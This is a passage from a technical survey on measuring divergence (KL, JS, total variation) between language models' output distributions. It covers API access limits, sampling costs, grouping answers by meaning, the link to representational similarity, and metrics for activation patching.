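| Full distributions | Exact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
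| Scoring of any text | Any chosen token | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logprobs for B's own output | Bounds from top-k lists | Yes | Yes | Only by reweighting |
| Samples only | Frequencies | Lower bound, or ranking of several open models | Lower bound | Lower bounds |

Several commercial APIs work as described in the third row. For each text that B writes, adding up the returned logprobs gives ln B(y), and running A on the same text gives ln A(y). These two numbers are enough to compute the plain Monte Carlo estimate of KL(B||A) and the one-model estimate of TV. For example, a text with a log-probability of −120 under B and −123 under A contributes 3 nats to the KL average and 0.95 to the TV average.

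The sampling settings have to match the logprobs, and the API has to report a logprob for every token it generates. If B generates a token outside its list and the API returns only a placeholder, the smallest probability on the list can replace the missing one. This makes B(y) too high, if anything, so both estimates err upwards.

Estimating KL(A||B) requires B's probabilities for texts sampled from A, which B's API does not provide. The usual JS estimator has the same problem, since half of its texts come from A. The other half can still be used, because averaging ln(2B(y)/(A(y) + B(y))) over texts y sampled from B estimates KL(B||m), where m is the equal mixture of A and B. JS is between KL(B||m)/2 and KL(B||m)/2 + 0.35 nats.

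Some APIs let users supply the beginning of an answer for the model to continue. A researcher can then feed A's text to B one token at a time and look up the probability of each next token in B's list. This takes one request per token, fails when the token isn't on the list, and requires the two models to split text in the same way. When it works, the researcher can estimate KL(A||B) and JS.

If both models are closed and report logprobs only for their own output, neither can score the other's texts. The remaining options are top-k lists at chosen prompts and methods that need only samples.

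### Reweighting texts from the other model

KL(A||B) can in principle be estimated from B's texts. Each text gets a weight r = A(y)/B(y), which makes up for how often B writes it compared with A, and the average of r ln r is KL(A||B). The K5 estimator in Zhang and Ba does this for single tokens. JS also has a reweighted form, in which each text contributes

½ [ r ln( 2r / (1 + r) ) + ln( 2 / (1 + r) ) ]

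Both estimators are unbiased if B can write every text that A can, but the weights can be enormous. Take the two-symbol example again, in which the models' probabilities differ by 0.01 at every token, with A as the model that uses 0.50 and B as the one that uses 0.51:

| Length in tokens | KL(A‖B) | Standard deviation, one text from A | Standard deviation, one reweighted text from B |
|---|---|---|---|
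| 500 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 4.5 | about 670,000 |

At 500 tokens, reweighting loses little accuracy. At 50,000, the estimate depends on texts that B almost never generates, and an average over 1,000 texts will nearly always be far below the true 10 nats. The sample won't look unusual, because the texts with large weights are the ones missing from it. But an average weight well below 1 indicates that the sample has missed texts A often generates. The TV estimate from B's texts doesn't have this problem, since no text can contribute more than 1.

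Reweighting is therefore safest for single tokens and short answers, or for models that are close. For longer texts, it is usually better to report KL(B||A) and TV, and to use TV to bound JS. For example, if TV is 0.30, JS is between 0.045 and 0.208 nats.

### What it costs to work without probabilities

Price and colleagues proved how many queries it takes to estimate TV between two models' distributions over whole texts. In each query, the researcher chooses the beginning of a text and gets a model's next-token distribution or, with sample access, one random next token. The table gives the number of queries needed to get within ε of the true TV at least 90% of the time, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the text length, K is the largest number of tokens possible at any step, and σ is the typical relative error of a returned probability.

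| Access | Queries | n = 500, K = 20, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | n/ε² | 200,000 |
| Noisy probabilities | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | 236,000 if σ = 0.019 |
| Samples only | n²K/ε² | 2 billion |

The figures in the last column are only rough because they leave out constant factors. With exact probabilities, any method needs at least n/ε² queries, up to a constant factor. With samples only, Price and colleagues prove that any method needs at least about nK/ε² queries, which is 4 million here, so a method that needs far fewer queries than theirs may exist. The best earlier guarantee grew with n³/ε⁵ and with the size of the vocabulary.

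Noise has little effect as long as nσ² is small. Price and colleagues measured σ = 0.019 for vLLM in one of their batch settings. At that level, noise would start to dominate only in texts longer than about 2,800 tokens.

Working from samples takes many more queries because the program has to estimate the probabilities. To find the probability of one text, it requests many next tokens after each prefix and counts how often the text's actual token comes up. It then multiplies the 500 frequencies, so a bad estimate at any one position spoils the result. To save queries, Price and colleagues score many texts roughly and a few both roughly and accurately, then use the differences on those few to correct the average for the rest. On real data with noisy probabilities, this saved up to about a quarter of the queries compared with the best fixed number of repetitions.

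They also measured how many more queries the estimator needs with samples than with exact probabilities, using two artificial models that generate 128 binary symbols and have a known TV of 0.388. To reach a typical error of 0.05, it needed about 600 times as many. The gap widens as the target error shrinks. Halving the error took about four times as many queries with probabilities, but nearly nine times as many with samples.

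The result was worse for vLLM and SGLang serving the same Qwen model. The least likely token in a typical 500-token story had a probability of about 0.0008, so resolving every token takes more than 1,000 samples at each position. With 250,000 samples per story, or 500 per position, a simple estimator recovered only 0.16 of the TV of 0.586. A token with probability 0.0008 is missing from 500 samples about two times in three, and if it is missing from both sets of samples, the estimator counts the story as no difference.

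These requirements assume that the researcher can choose how a text begins. If an API returns only complete answers, comparing distributions can take impractically many samples in the worst case. Price and colleagues cite results showing that even testing whether two distributions over n binary symbols are equal can take about 2^(n/2) samples, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ for 128 symbols.

### What samples still allow

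The worst case does not arise when there are few possible labels. With N sampled answers and k possible labels, the expected TV between the observed label frequencies and the true probabilities is at most ½√((k − 1)/N). This bound falls to 0.05 with 200 answers for three labels and 2,000 answers for 21 labels.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked people and models how likely a speaker thinks something is, given a statement such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". The 21 possible answers were the multiples of 5 from 0 to 100. They judged that estimating a model's full distribution would take too many samples for each combination of phrase, speaker and statement, so they limited their analysis of these distributions to OpenAI models that returned the top 20 probabilities.

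In a separate check, they asked four models whether each statement was true, false or unknown, and took the most common of seven answers. Seven answers are often enough to identify a clear favourite, but they only give frequencies in steps of about 0.14, which is too coarse for most divergences.

For labels with a natural order, TV ignores how far probability moves, so it is the same whether probability shifts from 50 to 55 or from 50 to 95. Belem and colleagues also compared histograms with the Wasserstein distance, which takes this into account.

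Labels also give lower bounds on the divergence between distributions over longer texts, again because of the data processing inequality. If A refuses a request 30% of the time and B refuses it 12% of the time, the TV between their complete answers is at least 0.18, KL(A||B) is at least 0.115 nats and JS is at least 0.025. The labels can come from any rule for sorting texts, including a trained classifier. If a classifier correctly names the source of 65% of new texts, half of them from each model, TV is at least 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the models are similar, since they may differ in ways the classifier doesn't detect.

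These bounds hold for the true frequencies, but small samples exaggerate differences. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time, two sets of 100 answers from that model will show an average TV of about 0.05. Comparing two random halves of one model's answers gives a baseline for samples the size of each half.

We can also use samples from B to rank several open models by how close they are to B. KL(B||A) is B's cross-entropy under A minus B's own entropy. We can't compute the entropy, and therefore KL(B||A) itself, without B's probabilities, but the entropy is the same for every A, so it cancels when we compare two open models. If B's answers have an average log-probability of −310 under one open model and −325 under another, KL(B||A) is 15 nats lower for the first.

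## What a distance between outputs shows about concepts and beliefs

Inferring that two models share concepts or beliefs from a small KL, JS or TV value requires further assumptions, though researchers sometimes treat such a value as a sign that they do. When researchers compare refusal rates, they use a category they chose for its meaning, but they can compute KL, JS and TV between tokens or whole texts without choosing one.

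### Words with the same meaning

Suppose a model answers "Is a whale a mammal?" with "yes" 60% of the time, "yeah" 20% and "no" 20%. One round of fine-tuning moves 30 percentage points from "yes" to "yeah", so the model becomes more casual. A different round moves 30 points from "yes" to "no" instead, so the model now gives the wrong answer half the time.

| Measure | Casual, by token | Wrong, by token | Casual, grouped | Wrong, grouped |
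|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| KL(original‖changed) | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0 | 0.193 |
| JS | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0 | 0.051 |

The two models have the same values in the first two columns because the formulas don't depend on what the tokens mean. The last two columns count "yes" and "yeah" as one answer. Under that grouping, the casual model hasn't changed, while the other has gone from 80% "yes" to 50%. The other model's KL and JS are slightly lower than in the first two columns because grouping discards the shift between "yes" and "yeah".

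The same problem affects multiple-choice tests. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that strings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. If the right answer is listed only as "computer", probability that goes to "PC" counts against it. They correct for this by adjusting each option's probability for how likely that option already is in that kind of task.

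*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition as the total probability of an option's synonyms minus the probability of the option itself, summed over the options. The competition can't change the model's choice if strings outside the list of options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.35, the gap is 0.15, so 0.10 outside the list can't change the choice. But even a small difference in how two models divide probability between synonyms can raise the divergence between them.

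### What a grouping assumes

The mildest way to group tokens is to merge different written forms of the same word. *Oops, Wait* (2026), which studies words that signal a change of direction in a model's reasoning, adds the probabilities of "Wait" and "wait", with or without a leading space. This is reasonable for "wait", but the same rule would merge "US" with "us".

Grouping by meaning is harder because a token can have several meanings. *Conceptizer* (2026), a training method that uses a fixed list of concepts, assigns the token for "safety" to nine concepts and some tokens to none. It divides a token's contribution equally among its concepts and gives tokens without a concept an outcome of their own. A researcher could apply the same fixed shares to two models and compare the results, but equal shares don't reflect which meaning applies in context.

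Whole answers give more context. Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer. To compute it, researchers put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes how a program compares each new answer with the existing groups and starts a new group if none matches. To compare two models this way, a researcher should sort both models' answers into the same set of groups and then compute the divergence between the models' group frequencies.

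The program that judges implication makes mistakes. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a language model's groupings agreed with a human rater's on roughly 80% of answer pairs. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs that a smaller model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. Wrong merges can hide a real difference between two models, and missed merges can make the models appear to differ when they don't.

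Even an accurate grouping may suit one question and not another. In a study of medical answers, *Calibrated?* (2026) told a model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class. Under that rule, a model that always recommends ibuprofen and one that always recommends naproxen have a divergence of zero. That result suits a study of general treatment strategy but not a study of prescribing. The paper calls the clustering of open-ended answers "inherently underdetermined".

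Implication is the wrong test of whether two commands to software are equivalent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) scored uncertainty measures on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grouping commands by implication scored 0.60, while counting only identical commands as equal scored 0.75. This was one test with one model, but the explanation is convincing. Two commands are equivalent if they call the same functions with equivalent arguments, whether or not one text implies the other.

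The Wasserstein distance replaces strict groups with a distance between each pair of tokens. It multiplies each amount of probability moved by the distance it moves, and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose "yes" and "yeah" are 0.1 apart and both are 1 away from "no". The casual model is then 0.03 from the original, and the wrong one is 0.30 away. If all different tokens are 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals TV. If tokens are 0 apart within a group and 1 apart between groups, it equals the grouped TV.

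The costs then contain the assumptions about meaning. *SOL* notes that token sequences have "no natural semantic ground metric" and takes its distances from a language model's internal states, so the result depends partly on which model supplies them. Large vocabularies also require a lot of computation. *WASD* (2026), which uses the Wasserstein distance to train student models, points out that a common shortcut gives identical distributions a nonzero cost, and corrects for this.

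### Similar outputs from different internals

Even a near-zero divergence doesn't show that two models represent their inputs similarly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a family of models that includes most language models.

In these models, the network turns a context x into a vector f(x), its representation, and each token y has a vector g(y). The logit of y is the dot product of f(x) and g(y). Earlier work had shown that if two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough, then one model's representations are a linear transformation of the other's, meaning that a single matrix converts between them. One might therefore expect that if two models give nearly equal probabilities, a single matrix would approximately convert one model's representations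 into the other's.

The proof that similar output distributions don't guarantee similar representations starts with a model whose contexts form clusters, each pointing most closely towards the vector of its correct token. A second model rearranges the token vectors and moves each cluster along with its token. Each context keeps the same angle to its correct token, but the clusters have different neighbours, and for some rearrangements no matrix converts one layout into the other. Making all the token vectors longer pushes the probability of the correct token towards 1 in both models, so the KL, TV and JS between their outputs go to zero while the context representations don't change.

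Nielsen and colleagues computed this for two such models. The last column is the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if each set of representations is a linear transformation of the other.

| Length of token vectors | KL | Similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Differences between two models' concepts may appear only in very small probabilities. Suppose both models give "cat" a probability of 0.998 after some text. The first gives "dog" 0.0019 and "car" 0.0001, and the second swaps those two probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats, but the first model makes "dog" 19 times as likely as "car", and the second does the reverse. This may reflect quite different representations of what resembles a cat.

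Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance that doesn't weight tokens by their probability. For each token y, it includes the term

√Varₓ[ ln p(y|x)/ψₚ(y) − ln q(y|x)/ψ_q(y) ]

The variance is taken over inputs x. The scale ψₚ(y) is the standard deviation over inputs of the difference between y's log-probability and that of a fixed reference token. The distance takes the largest value among these terms, similar terms for the reference token, and matching terms that swap the roles of inputs and tokens. Two more terms, with a small weight, compare the scales and make the distance a metric.

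If this log-likelihood variance distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. Computing the distance also requires log-probabilities for all but one token, which a top-k list does not provide.

The theorem shows what is possible but doesn't show how common it is. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. One version's representations placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other's placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL between them was about 1.1 nats. Because the KL was this large, the experiment shows that equally good models can differ internally, but it doesn't show this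 for models with a small KL. The representations had only two dimensions, which left little room for the ten classes. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance, the root mean squared distance between the two models' logits after shifting each set to average zero. In the "cat" example it is 4.2. A small logit distance guarantees similar representations, and a small KL guarantees a small logit distance if no probability falls below some minimum τ:

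(logit distance)² ≤ 4 (ln τ)² / τ · KL

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 10⁻⁵, so the factor multiplying KL is at least 53 million. Even a KL of 0.001 nats allows a squared logit distance of 53,000, so the guarantee is useless in practice. Replacing KL with JS doesn't improve the guarantee much.

The follow-up also trained students to imitate a teacher that recognizes 33 classes of birds and 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. It then tested whether a linear classifier could predict the attributes from each model's representations.

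| Model | Accuracy on bird class | Accuracy on attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained with KL | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Students trained with logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 and 0.75 |

Guessing would get an attribute right 3% of the time, so the student trained with KL had lost almost all the attributes in a linearly readable form, although it named the birds as well as its teacher. But the students trained with logit distance also ended up closer to the teacher in KL, so the result doesn't show what happens when KL is equal. Nielsen and colleagues leave experiments on language models to future work. They note that the logit distance may make a student copy noise if the teacher's small probabilities mean nothing.

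Comparing weights directly doesn't solve the problem either, because very different weights can compute the same function. Kishino and colleagues found that late in the training of the Pythia models, the squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while KL grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps therefore multiplied the squared distance by about ten, but KL by only about 1.6.

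### How the measure changes a patching result

Interpretability researchers also use output measures to find which parts of a model perform a particular function. In activation patching, they run a model on a clean prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but replace one component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component probably carries information about the Eiffel Tower.

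Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared three ways to score the effect: the change in the probability of "Paris", the change in the logit difference (the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome"), and how much the patch lowers the KL divergence from the clean run's distribution to the current run's.

Zhang and Nanda compared probability and logit difference on 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL. When they corrupted the prompts by substituting another landmark, the last token of the subject appeared 4.33 times as important as the middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times as important by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the two measures gave opposite rankings of the two positions. This affects an earlier hypothesis that models recall facts mainly at the last token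 of the subject.

Probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. Researchers had already found two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) in GPT-2 Small that make "Mary" less likely after "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". In the corrupted run, "Mary" had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads scored −0.022, short of the detection threshold of −0.027. KL and logit difference detected both heads.

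KL and logit difference can also give different results. When the corruption was noise, logit difference detected three of the four heads in one known group and KL detected two. Zhang and Nanda generally prefer logit difference because it isn't affected by components that raise the logits of all names equally. Suppose "Mary" has probability 0.40, "John" 0.10 and other words 0.50, and a component adds 1 to both names' logits. The logit difference doesn't change, but the probability of "Mary" rises to 0.58 and the KL from the original is 0.12 nats. But logit difference also misses a component that makes the model write something other than either name. KL covers the whole distribution, and Zhang and Nanda consider it reasonable for this work as well.

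Later research hasn't settled on one measure. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses KL, both for the next token and for several tokens jointly. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a contrast in logit difference as the canonical statistic for tasks like the one with John and Mary. If an answer has several tokens, that paper uses only the first.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, had numerical problems with KL and used the difference in probability between two groups of words, such as singular and plural verbs. They found that the prompt templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small fell into two sets, which had almost no important connections in common. A study that tests several measures on a single template may therefore miss the larger source of variation, which is the wording of the prompt.

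Yang and colleagues studied the effect of rounding errors by removing connections one at a time and measuring the KL divergence from the intact model. Rounding errors mostly affected scores below about 10⁻⁶. These errors changed which minor connections passed a threshold but hardly changed the ranking of the most important ones.

A high score doesn't necessarily identify the best place to change a model's behaviour, either. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the components where a behaviour is easiest to see are not always the ones where intervening works best.

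### What counts as a large value

People disagree with one another, so a TV of 0.57 between a model's judgments and people's may be less large than it sounds. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) had people and language models label statements as showing solidarity with migrants, opposition to it, both or neither, with several subtypes. They compared the distributions of labels for each statement with at least three human labels.

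| Comparison | TV | JS as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Human group and human group | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Three models combined and humans | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Single models and humans | 0.57–0.59 | 0.48–0.50 |
| Shuffled model labels and humans | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The last row assigns the models' labels to the wrong statements, so it shows how large TV would be if a model ignored the content. Single models are a little under halfway from human agreement (0.45) to no relation (0.75), and the combination of three is much closer to human agreement. The JS values must be in bits or be square roots, because they are too large to be divergences in nats. A TV of 0.45 limits JS to 0.31 nats.

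Part of the gap between single models and people comes from the format of the data. Each single model gave all its probability to one label, while a human group could divide its votes. If people split 60 to 40 between two labels, two random pairs of people have an average TV of 0.36, although they come from the same population, and one random person has an average TV of 0.48 from the others. This 0.12 difference equals the gap between 0.45 and 0.57, so a single person might be about as far from the human groups as the best single model is. Comparing each annotator with the rest, as Kostikova and colleagues do for their accuracy scores, would be a fairer baseline for a single model.

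A useful baseline for comparing two models is the same model trained again with a different random seed. The typical KL that Kishino and colleagues found for fine-tuning was about four times the effect of a new seed.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) also uses the expected KL between seeds and explains why correlation is a poor substitute. Two untrained models give nearly uniform probabilities, so the KL between them is tiny. But their small deviations from uniform are random, so the correlation between their predictions is close to zero.

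### What outputs can establish about beliefs

A large difference in outputs is strong evidence that two models behave differently. If TV on a prompt is 0.50 and the estimate is sound, one model produces some set of outputs 50 percentage points more often than the other. Researchers can establish this without examining the models' internals, so they can do it for closed models and for models with completely different designs. They still have to rule out sampling settings as the cause before attributing the difference to training.

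A small difference is weaker evidence because it covers only the tested prompts. Suppose one model has read that a coin landed heads once and tails once, and another has read that it landed heads 50 times and tails 50 times. If both reason well, they give "heads" a probability of 0.50 for the next toss, and every divergence is zero. But if the coin then lands heads three times in a row, an ideal reasoner who began by treating every bias as equally likely would give "heads" 0.71 in the first case and 0.51 in the second. The models agreed about the next toss but had different amounts of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) studies this distinction in language models, also with a coin of unknown bias. To detect the distinction, a comparison has to include prompts with new evidence or longer continuations.

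Belief is easier to infer from many related questions than from one. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's underlying belief about each case from many responses and tested how well a single question about the probability could replace them. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance. For weak models, it was a much poorer summary, and their beliefs were also less consistent with their actions.

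The way a researcher obtains the probabilities can matter as much as the model. When Meister and colleagues compared GPT-4 with survey respondents from particular groups, the average TV depended heavily on the method:

| Source of the distribution | TV from real answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, log-probabilities | 0.550 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.363 |
| GPT-4, 30 answers in a row | 0.278 |
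| GPT-4, log-probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.273 |
| GPT-4, percentages written as text | 0.229 |

GPT-4's raw log-probabilities matched these groups' answers less closely than a uniform distribution did, while the percentages it wrote were much closer. Temperature scaling removed most of the gap, which suggests that the raw probabilities were mainly too concentrated on a few answers. In a simpler test, the prompt stated the bias of a coin. The models could write the correct percentages, but their log-probabilities for heads and tails were still far from the stated bias.
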